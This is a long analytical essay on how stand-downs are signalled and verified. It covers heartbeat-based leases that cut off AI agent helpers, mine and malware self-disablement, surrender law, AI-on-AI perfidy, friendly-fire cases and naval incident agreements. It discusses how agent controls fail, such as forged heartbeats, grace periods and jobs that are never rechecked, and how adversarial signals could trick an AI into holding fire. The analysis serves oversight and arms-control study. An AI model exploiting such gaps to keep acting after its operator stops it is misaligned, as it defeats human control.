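Gray and Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, adapts the idea to AI agents that start helpers:

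1. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds.
2. Each helper attaches a recent heartbeat whenever it asks a service to do something.
3. The service checks the signature with a key it has stored, and checks the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old.
4. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the helpers soon have none recent enough to use.

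No order to stop has to reach the helpers, and the service does not have to contact anyone. The longest time that a helper can go on acting is

W ≤ (oldest heartbeat accepted) + (interval between heartbeats) + (clock error).

Deochake predicts that, with heartbeats every 10 seconds, agents will lose access within 40 seconds, compared with an hour for a typical access token. In a test with 49 agents in four levels, all lost access within the predicted time.

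This would have helped the trading firm with its forty helpers, but only at services that check heartbeats. A service that has already accepted a job may never check again, so it still needs a fence. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can also forge heartbeats.

The rival also worries that the firm holds the key and can restart the heartbeats whenever it likes. The two firms could agree that each renewal needs a second signature from a neutral party. The firm would probably refuse this for its whole business, but it might accept it for a narrow permission, such as contacting the rival's website.

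Leases also block legitimate work, because a service that receives no heartbeat refuses the request whether the operator has stopped the agent or a cable has failed. Deochake reduces wrongful refusals to 0.01%, even when the network loses many messages, by preparing heartbeats in advance, sending them by several routes and allowing a grace period. However, the grace period gives the same extra time to an agent whose operator has withdrawn its authority.

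In the harbour case, a lease would keep the jammed boat from exploding, because the jamming that blocks its recall would also block its renewals. The boat would still hit something at 35 knots. Few operators would install a lease, because it has the same weakness to jammers as the geographical lock.

### Mines that disarm themselves

Governments have nevertheless agreed to require that some weapons become harmless by themselves. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines (reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

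The one-hour limit works like a lease, but it would be far too long for the jammed boat, which could travel 35 nautical miles in that time. The rule for anchored mines would suit the drifting boat better, because the boat's charge could lock as soon as its engine failed.

The convention had large gaps. Countries without suitable mines only had to convert theirs "as soon as possible", and the rules bound nobody unless every country in the war had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the rules have never strictly applied in any war since, although they have influenced customary law. The convention shows that rival states could agree on such a design, but it is weak evidence that they will use one under pressure.

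*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel land mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up mechanism, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up has to work in 99% of the mines that fail to destroy themselves.

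The back-up is self-deactivation, which the protocol defines as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery. Self-destruction requires a working mechanism, but a mine that needs battery power to explode will go dead when the battery runs down, even if nobody can reach it and most of its other parts have broken. The boats could have a similar battery for their charges, with enough power for one attack.

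The protocol also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which goes off when someone tampers with the mine, can still work after the mine has deactivated. Software can have the same fault if a program set to restart the agent keeps running after the agent has stopped.

A field of 1,000 mines that only just met the one-in-1,000 limit would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one live mine after 120 days. The protocol therefore still requires the parties to clear or otherwise deal with their mines once the fighting ends. It also lets them lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these timers inside a marked and fenced area, but only if soldiers monitor it, which is the work that a timer is supposed to save.

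### Stuxnet's end date

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, also had a built-in limit on its spread. It checked the date on each machine and stopped copying itself to USB sticks after 24 June 2012, according to Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012). The rest of the code could still run, so the date did not end the attack on machines that were already infected.

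The date was also easy to change. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* traces it to eight bytes in the worm's settings. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version that was to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. Its developers had already compiled a more aggressive successor on 22 June, so a defender who found the first date and relaxed on 5 July would have missed the new version.

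SecurityWeek's *After Stuxnet Dies, Iran's State Media Calls It Failure* quotes a Kaspersky researcher who thought the attackers had probably planned to retire or replace Stuxnet by June 2012. The receiver can therefore learn from an expiry date when one version will stop, but needs other evidence that nobody is preparing the next one.

### Soldiers as a tripwire

Countries also use tripwires to make threats believable. A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack, but an attacker would have to kill its soldiers, and their deaths would be expected to bring their country into the war. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the Allied garrison of about 12,000 in West Berlin.

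In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that small tripwire forces deter attacks. They argue that deaths do not reliably lead to war. Attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. They also argue that an attacker may win before help arrives. In a 2016 RAND Corporation war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of two Baltic capitals in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast argue that a large American force deterred North Korea from invading the South in 1949, and that a small one did not in 1950.

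Nobody invaded West Berlin, which fits the theory, but as with the quiet boundary, the lack of an invasion does not show whether the garrison prevented one. Reiter and Poast point out that the archives show no Soviet plan to invade, so there may have been nothing to deter. Some scholars still defend small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes it hard for a country to abandon its commitment once its troops are there.

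An automatic response would largely answer the first objection, because guns that fire when a boat crosses a line do not depend on whether voters are angry enough. It would not answer the second, because the boats might still get through before the guns could stop them, or the operator might destroy the radar first. Clingendael's *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026) warns that NATO's visible forces in the Baltic states may similarly encourage a pre-emptive strike. Several small sensors that are hard to find would protect the harbour better than one prominent radar station.

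### Automatic penalties

A tripwire can also set off a penalty instead of an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses one version that uses escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the sender forfeits if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest find three difficulties when the sender is a state about to gain powerful AI. The state could wait until it had its property back and then attack. Like other penalties, the deposit might become trivial as the state grew richer. A state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

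They suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The deposit would never have to end, because the United States could go on using the chips. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them, but would have to act quickly, before American forces reached them.

Automatic degradation needs no third party to hold the asset. For example, if sensors detected that a state had launched a first strike, a switch could cut the power to that state's military data centres. The penalty could also be a temporary lock. But the state might build new data centres without the switch, so its rivals would still have to look for hidden sites.

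The UN has used a similar structure for sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic degradation should have a similar override. A dominant state might use an override to escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could be disastrous.

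### When the alarm is false

Suppose the harbour is 99% confident that the operator has stood down. On any day, an honest operator has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm by accident, and a pretender has a 5% chance of setting it off. An alarm is therefore only five times as likely from a pretender, and it should lower the harbour's confidence from 99% to about 95%. That drop justifies calling back the gun crews if the harbour's threshold is still 99%. But if the alarm fired the guns automatically, they would be attacking an honest operator about 95% of the time. Over 90 days, an honest operator would have about a 60% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

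An enemy of both sides could also set off the tripwire deliberately. Patell and Guest note that this requires faking a signal, whereas a weapon that unlocks only when attacked can be fooled by blocking one. Forging a signed message is usually harder than jamming it. With radar the reverse may be true, since towing a decoy across the line could be easier than hiding a real boat.

A second sensor of a different kind reduces errors that come from faulty equipment. If each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, and they fail independently, both will do so on only one day in 10,000. But if each detects 90% of real crossings, only 81% of crossings will set off both. The harbour could therefore call its crews when either sensor sounds, but fire only when both do. The second sensor would not protect an honest operator whose boat really had drifted across the line.

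The danger is greater if both sides have automatic responses. The harbour's guns might fire on a drifting boat, and the operator's system might treat the shots as an attack and launch more boats, restarting the conflict without anyone deciding to. A pause for a human decision could prevent this, although it would also give a pretender more time. At the harbour, the pause need not delay the defence, because the gun crews take 15 minutes to get ready and the defenders can use that time to ask the operator what has happened.

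## Surrender and feigned surrender in the law of war

Soldiers had a way to stand down under fire long before anyone built an autonomous weapon. A soldier who surrenders stops fighting and trusts the enemy to stop shooting. Three articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protect this exchange:

- **Article 40** forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis.
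- **Article 41** forbids attacking anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.
- **Article 37** forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender is a standard example.

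In the first section, the receiver could go on countering the sender until it was confident enough to stop. A soldier facing raised hands has much less freedom and must cease fire once the intention to surrender is clear, even if the stakes would otherwise justify waiting for better evidence.

Captors can still limit the harm that someone feigning surrender could do. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) advises them to keep their guns trained on the people surrendering, order those people to leave their weapons behind and approach slowly, and then restrain and search them.

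Feigned surrender also harms people who later surrender honestly. In Iraq in 2003, fighters who had pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes. American soldiers then became far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not follow the expected procedure. Sri Lanka's army chief said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers often hid suicide bombers among people surrendering, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking prisoners.

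### When a surrender takes effect

The treaty does not list the acts that count as surrender. Jasutis and colleagues, drawing on a 2018 article by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, propose a test with three questions:

1. Have the people surrendering done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to fight?
2. Could the enemy reasonably be expected to notice this and respond?
3. Have they submitted unconditionally to their captors?

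A person who surrenders must make the surrender clear. The European Court of Human Rights applied this rule in a case about the 1956 uprising in Budapest. An insurgent leader drew a hidden handgun during an argument with an officer, and the officer's men shot him. The court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, and held that someone in his position had to at least raise his hands.

The second question matters most in a fast attack. In 1991, American tanks fitted with ploughs filled in Iraqi trenches and buried soldiers who had tried to surrender. An official US report argued that an offer of surrender must come when the other side can receive and act on it. The US military's manual also requires that it be feasible to accept the offer. Jasutis and colleagues disagree, arguing that Article 41 protects people from the moment they clearly express their intention to surrender, even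 if no one can take them prisoner.

During the Iraq war that began in 2003, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Jasutis and colleagues agree with a scholar who called this advice "dogmatic and wrong". The crew could not land and take prisoners, but it had understood the signal. Captors who cannot hold their prisoners must release them unharmed, even if the prisoners may rejoin the enemy. The law therefore does not require proof that a person has lost the ability to resume fighting.

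Submission has to continue as long as the captors are in control. During the battle for Mosul in 2017, Iraqi forces told Islamic State (ISIS) fighters who claimed to be surrendering to come forward in small groups. The fighters, who had been planning a mass suicide attack, refused. The demand was a good test because fighters who were really surrendering could easily have complied, but complying would have ruined the planned attack.

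### Signals on land, at sea and in the air

On land, soldiers usually signal surrender by putting down their weapons and raising their hands. A white flag is more ambiguous. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, but the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. In the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers at Goose Green raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept their surrender were shot dead. The incident is disputed, but the shots may have come from other Argentines who did not know about the flag.

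Vehicle crews have their own ways to signal surrender. According to *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), a tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew goes on deck. These are good signals because a crew standing outside its tank cannot fire the gun.

Surrender is hardest to signal from an aircraft. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) lists waggling the wings as a signal, but Sparrow knows of no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender. A pilot could announce the surrender by radio, drop the aircraft's weapons and lower its landing gear. Parachuting out is clearer, and the law forbids attacking an airman who parachutes from an aircraft in distress.

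### The German submarines in May 1945

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, many of its submarines were still at sea, where the Allies could not see them. *Surrender of Navy*, an N.Z. Press Association news report of 8 May, gives the British Admiralty's orders to the submarines, and *Germany's Navy Surrenders* adds that they had to report their positions in plain language. Each order either gave the Allies something to check or made it harder for a crew to keep fighting.

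| Order to the submarine | What the Allies could check | What a pretender would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Whether the submarine was in view | Its concealment |
| Fly a black flag or pennant | Whether a surfaced submarine was claiming to surrender | Almost nothing |
| Report its position, uncoded, to the nearest Allied radio station | Whether it was where it claimed to be | The secrecy of its location |
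| Sail on the surface to a port chosen by the Allies | Whether it kept to its route | Its freedom to approach a target |

The position report harms a pretender more than an honest sender, which is the kind of signal that was needed earlier at the harbour. The flag was easy to copy, but a pilot could use it to identify which surfaced submarines to spare.

*The German Surrender Documents* show that the Allies required information from the German command as well as the crews. The command had to hand over its naval codes, radio call signs and the locations of all its submarines, so the Allies could compare each crew's report with the list and notice which submarines were missing. It also had to supply charts of its minefields, because the mines could still sink ships after every crew had surrendered.

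Silence did not count as surrender. A naval spokesman quoted in *On the Seas*, a newspaper report from that month, said the Allies would immediately attack any submarine that stayed submerged. The report estimated the German fleet at 200 to 300 submarines and warned that some might not have heard the order. Warships would probably keep escorting convoys until every submarine was accounted for, and months might pass before the Allies could treat a missing one as lost.

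According to Legion Magazine, at least 150 submarines surrendered. A message of 8 May had told the crews not to scuttle them. Scuttling a submarine would also have ended its threat, but unless someone saw it sink, the Allies could not have told it apart from one still hunting.

A crew that followed the orders could still be attacked. The Naval Historical Society of Australia records that the submarine U-1009 reported its position at noon on 9 May, between Shetland and the Faroe Islands. That afternoon, a British aircraft attacked it by mistake. The submarine kept to its course and reached a Scottish loch the next morning. Its position report had evidently not protected it, so a receiver that requires such reports also has to pass them to everyone who might shoot.

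The harbour could set similar terms for the boats, such as slowing to five knots, reporting their positions and steering for a particular anchorage. The four boats that turned back could comply. The drifting boat could report its position but not steer. The jammed boat would not receive the terms and would keep coming, so under the rule of 1945 the harbour would attack it.

### What an uncrewed boat is owed

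The harbour could attack the jammed boat without breaking Article 41, because that article protects persons and nobody is aboard. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) notes that an enemy may generally attack an object such as an uncrewed boat if it is a military objective. Sparrow, writing about ethics rather than law, presumes there is no moral duty to spare a "surrendered" machine unless human lives are directly at stake. The harbour could therefore probably sink the other four boats too, even while they are heading home.

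An object is a military objective, and so may be attacked, only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that attacking an object is unlawful once that advantage has gone. This might protect a boat with no charge and a wrecked engine, but probably not a working boat, because it could attack again next week. An operator may therefore have to make its boat useless to gain the protection that a soldier gains by clearly giving up the fight.

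The law does little to punish a false stand-down either. Perfidy means abusing an enemy's trust in legal protection, and no rule protects an uncrewed boat merely because it has stopped. If the operator falsely announced that its boats had stood down, this would therefore seem to be a lawful ruse rather than perfidy. It would be different if the boats flew white flags to suggest that people aboard were surrendering, or transmitted the code of a hospital ship.

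The harbour's defenders may not know whether anyone is aboard a boat. Sparrow points out that robotic and crewed tanks may look alike, and that future vehicles may be able to operate either way. The defenders would have to take a clear signal of surrender from such a boat seriously, and an attacker with uncrewed boats could exploit that.

### Surrendering to a machine

People have already surrendered to uncrewed aircraft. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled their surrender to an American drone that was checking the damage from a naval bombardment. Ukraine later turned this into a procedure, which Jasutis and colleagues describe:

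1. A Russian soldier calls a hotline, which records personal details and gives the soldier a place to go.
2. The soldier waits there for a drone and raises both hands when it arrives.
3. The drone's operator moves it up and down to show that Ukraine has accepted the surrender.
4. The soldier follows the drone to Ukrainian troops. If the soldier loses sight of it, the soldier waits for another.

The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that the hotline was receiving 200 to 300 calls a day. The appointment ties the signal to a particular person, place and time, which makes it harder to fake than raised hands alone. The soldier also learns from the drone's movement that someone has understood. But a human operator interprets the gesture, and a soldier under sudden attack has no time to call the hotline.

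Sparrow doubts that autonomous weapons will soon be able to do the operator's job of recognising surrender. A machine might recognise a soldier but fail to notice that the soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands. The signs of surrender also vary between armies. Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising that someone intends to stop fighting and submit, to make this known, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. The machine would also have to detect feigned surrender. Otherwise its targets could signal surrender whenever it came near and resume fighting after it left.

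Wood replies that the law requires the person surrendering to express the intention clearly, so no one has to read minds. The weapon only has to recognise accepted acts, such as laying down arms and raising hands. Many of these acts also leave the person unable to do harm. Wood cites reports that South Korean sentry guns can recognise several signs of surrender.

The ICRC is more pessimistic. It points out that the law has no single agreed sign of surrender, and that a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. It therefore calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, and repeated the call when it reissued its paper in March 2026.

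Wood's reading fits the words of Article 41 better than Sparrow's, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the ICRC's example. A sensor that confuses those two movements fails to recognise the act itself, whatever the soldier intended.

Sparrow considers three standards for how often a machine may fail to recognise surrender: the actual record of human soldiers, the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose that soldiers in general miss 5% of surrenders, careful soldiers miss 3%, and a machine misses 2%. The machine meets the two human standards but still attacks 20 of every 1,000 people who surrender. Its mistakes may also be less random than a soldier's. If one soldier misunderstands a person's gesture, that person may survive and try again with another soldier, but if one drone cannot recognise the gesture, probably no drone running the same software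 will.

The time between launch and impact also matters. Someone who fires a fast weapon at a visible target can check for surrender just before launch. Sparrow notes that a heavy torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, during which its target could surrender, and thinks sinking the ship would then be a tragedy but not a war crime. An autonomous submarine that hunts across a wide area is harder to justify, because nobody has looked at its particular target. Wood accepts that Article 40 rules out a weapon that would guarantee the death of every enemy soldier. An autonomous weapon therefore needs at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or a limit such as a single strike.

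### When one machine deceives another

The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Velenczei, begins with a hypothetical ambush. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy that is transmitting recognised medical codes and moving like an evacuation. It recommends holding fire, and a second system accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, the convoy, which is entirely uncrewed, launches armed drones that kill the defenders.

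White, Kwik and Velenczei call this perfidy between machines, and their definition has four parts:

- One side simulates a signal of protected status.
- It designs the deception to work on the other side's AI.
- The AI responds as the law requires, for example by holding fire.
- The attacker exploits that response to harm people.

The intent must belong to the people who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system. If the system learned to deceive by itself and nobody foresaw it, the case falls outside the definition. A state could falsely claim that this had happened, and disproving the claim would probably require access to the weapon and its design records.

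Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, but the defenders' AI may not believe anything. White and colleagues propose a functional reading, under which a machine relies on a signal if the signal causes it to hold back an otherwise lawful attack. They argue that the rule exists to keep protective signals reliable, and that a fake medical code undermines that reliability whether it deceives a person or a program.

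They also warn that the more faithfully an army's machines respect protective signals, the easier those machines are to exploit. An attacker can study a consistent system, find a trick that works and use it against every copy. If the law allowed this, armies would have good reason to make their machines ignore the signals, which would endanger real ambulances.

This is a strong argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that Article 37 already contains one. A court trying someone for a war crime might well read "believe" narrowly. In the convoy case, prosecutors could avoid the problem by pointing to the humans on the defending side. Those humans told their system to spare vehicles with medical codes because they believed the codes marked medical vehicles, and the attacker betrayed that belief.

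That answer fails for a subtler attack that White and colleagues describe, in which the attacker transmits what seems to be random noise and the defenders' AI classifies it as a medical convoy. No human decided to trust the noise, so this would be perfidy only under the functional reading. That reading would also make perfidy hard to distinguish from camouflage. A pattern that makes a truck look like a rock to an AI is lawful camouflage, whereas one that makes it look like an ambulance would be perfidious. An attacker that tried thousands of patterns until the guns stopped firing might not know which kind it had found, so it would be hard to prove that it meant to abuse legal protection.

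Even the functional reading would not help the harbour much, because the definition requires a signal of protected status, and the message "our uncrewed boats have stood down" does not signal that status.

### An emblem that sensors can read

Machines may miss genuine signals as well as be fooled by fake ones. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) points out that many weapons do not check for a painted red cross. The SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks an object that meets two of three criteria for shape, material and temperature. A red cross painted on an armoured ambulance changes none of these, and the British army uses nearly identical armoured vehicles for its engineers and its medics.

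Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that several kinds of sensor could detect. It would combine passive markings with active signals, such as replies to radar, and software would learn to recognise it in poor conditions. To limit misuse, they consider encrypting and authenticating the signal.

Authentication would stop an attacker from inventing a medical code, as the convoy's designers might have done, but not from capturing an ambulance and using its transmitter. An attacker might also be able to replay a recorded signal unless each reply had to answer a fresh challenge, as in attestation. Systems that identify friendly forces, which the next section covers, have similar weaknesses.

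An emblem for surrender would be harder to introduce than one for ambulances, which have their protected status before the battle starts. A soldier may need to surrender at any moment, so would have to be carrying the device already. Sparrow finds such a "surrender beacon" plausible for ships, aircraft and tanks, but much less plausible for every infantry soldier, and even less for insurgents. If weapons recognised only the beacon, anyone who had lost theirs could not surrender to them.

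A beacon would suit the boats better, since the operator could install one in each. A signed reply to the harbour's challenge would prove that the signal came from that boat's beacon, but not that the boat had stopped attacking, because someone feigning surrender could switch on a genuine beacon.

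## Military deconfliction

Armed forces already use similar beacons to recognise their own aircraft, yet they sometimes shoot those aircraft down. Deconfliction means the arrangements forces use to avoid attacking or colliding with one another by mistake. Most of these show who or where someone is but reveal little about intent.

### Challenge and reply

Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which replies automatically to a coded signal from a radar station. IFF has several modes, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, which all Coalition aircraft used in the 2003 Iraq war. Mode 4 is encrypted, so an enemy needs the secret key to give the right reply.

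A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the system cannot identify a foe. An aircraft may fail to reply because it is hostile, because its device has broken, or because the interrogating station is using the wrong codes.

Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, and that enemy missiles never reply. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. But if 200 friendly aircraft return for every missile that arrives, about four of them will be silent, so a silent object is still a friendly aircraft four times out of five.

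### The Tornado and the Patriot

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The Royal Air Force inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know it had failed, so they could not follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery and had a less complete picture of the airspace.

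The automation made things worse because the computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than on those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they complied with their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's change of course would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

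Waiting can therefore produce evidence that no signal provides, although it would have been a terrible choice if the object had been a missile. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry also recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off. A sender that relies on a beacon to report a stand-down should test the beacon in the same way, since others may otherwise detect a beacon failure before the sender does.

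### The USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation.

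This time the known IFF faults were on the ship, a cruiser whose system had failed intermittently without the sailors on watch knowing. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

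The investigation still found the captain responsible and the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", given what the captain could have known. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's crew.

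Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer running the strike group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The message was true and came from the same side, so nobody had to consider whether it was a trick. The harbour would have about five minutes to act on a message from an enemy, which might be one.

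### Rules for ships that meet

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after their warships had harassed each other for years. It required ships to keep clear of one another and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. It also set signals for ships to show what they were doing, including one for towing survey equipment.

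A captain could send these signals falsely, but they work better than a stand-down message because neither captain wants a collision. A captain gains by signaling that the ship is towing a cable when it is, and usually gains little by pretending. The ban on aiming weapons provides physical evidence instead. The other side can see that a gun is pointing away, and the captain would need time to turn it, though its position doesn't show what the captain wants.

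The US and Soviet navies handled disputes themselves. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, gives an example from April 1980, when the USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises. The Americans alleged six violations in eight days and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, and with relations already bad over Afghanistan, the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans attended the review but declined invitations to the more extravagant parties.

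In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said the Soviets had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had also changed how their jets approached Soviet bombers.

The agreement made collisions rarer and less severe but did not end them, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships in the 1980s. The most recent US–Russian consultation recorded in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) was in May 2021.

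The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than 20 navies adopted in 2014, is weaker. Ships should use radio first, then flags, lights and sound signals if visibility is poor or the ships are very close, as China explained to the ASEAN Regional Forum (2019). The code provides a list of English terms and specifies uses for green, yellow and red flares. It also advises commanders not to aim weapons or fire-control radar at other ships, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*. An official quoted in that article acknowledged that the code would not stop anyone "intent on causing trouble".

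The code is voluntary, and nobody measures compliance, so disputes tend to end in accusation and denial. It doesn't cover coastguards, which cause many of the encounters that worry navies. Singapore proposed adding them in 2016, but Anthony and colleagues report that China resisted.

### The telephone line over Syria

By the autumn of 2015, American and Russian aircraft were bombing in the same Syrian airspace. That October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum that set rules for safe flying, fixed radio frequencies and opened a telephone line between headquarters. It also provided for a joint working group to discuss problems. The ministries did not publish the text.

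American and Russian aircraft never shot each other down in Syria, though it is hard to say how much the memorandum helped. The hotline failed badly on 17 September 2016, when a US-led coalition attacked Syrian soldiers near Deir ez-Zor after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. According to the American military's investigation, the coalition had given the Russians the wrong location beforehand. A Russian officer called during the attack, but waited to speak to the usual contact instead of passing on the message at once. The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during the 27-minute wait.

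In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American position near Khasham, Syria. American officers used the deconfliction line to call their Russian counterparts, who replied that the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft then bombed the force. A call can stop an attack only if the person who answers has authority over the attackers and admits it.

Political disputes could also interrupt the arrangement. In April 2017, after American missiles hit a Syrian air base, Russia announced that it was suspending the memorandum. A mistake in the air would have been especially dangerous at that time.

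### Missiles aimed at the sea

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other. American crews removed the targets from some missiles. Minuteman III missiles needed a target at all times, so their crews aimed them at the ocean.

Neither side could check whether the other had removed its targets, because a target is only data in a guidance computer. A state that had secretly kept its targets would have made the same announcement, so the announcement was almost no evidence that they were gone. Removing the targets was also easy to reverse. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, and two colleagues argued in 1997 that commanders could reload them within seconds.

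Defenders of the agreement valued it partly as a sign that the Cold War was over. They also argued that a missile launched by accident would land in the sea. An ocean target would save a city whether or not its inhabitants had believed the announcement. But Blair and colleagues warned that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would switch back to its wartime one. If so, the agreement did little to protect Americans even from an accidental launch.

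Proposals to take missiles off alert try to make the change slower to undo and easier to see. The times here are rough.

| Step | What the other side could check | Time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the targets | Almost nothing | Seconds or minutes |
| Lock a safety switch in each silo | Inspectors could visit a sample of silos | Hours or more, because technicians must go to each silo |
| Pile earth on the silo lids | Satellites could see it | Hours or more, with heavy machinery |
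| Store the warheads elsewhere | Inspectors could check the missiles and guard the store | Days for a few missiles, weeks for many |

The United States took the second step alone in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. Storing the warheads would be the most convincing of the four steps, but inspectors would have to verify it. American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces stopped in 2020, and the treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026.

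The main objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides might begin putting warheads back, and the one that finished first might be tempted to strike. Each side would know this. De-alerting is safest when both sides need about the same time to reverse it and each can see the other start, or when each has some forces that would survive a first strike. Missile submarines can serve this purpose, but they are very hard to inspect without giving away their positions.

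### An incidents agreement for machines

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), these actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had already proposed filling that gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would set rules for how autonomous vehicles behave around each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps open a hotline. The rules would govern behaviour because outsiders can watch what a drone does but cannot inspect its code.

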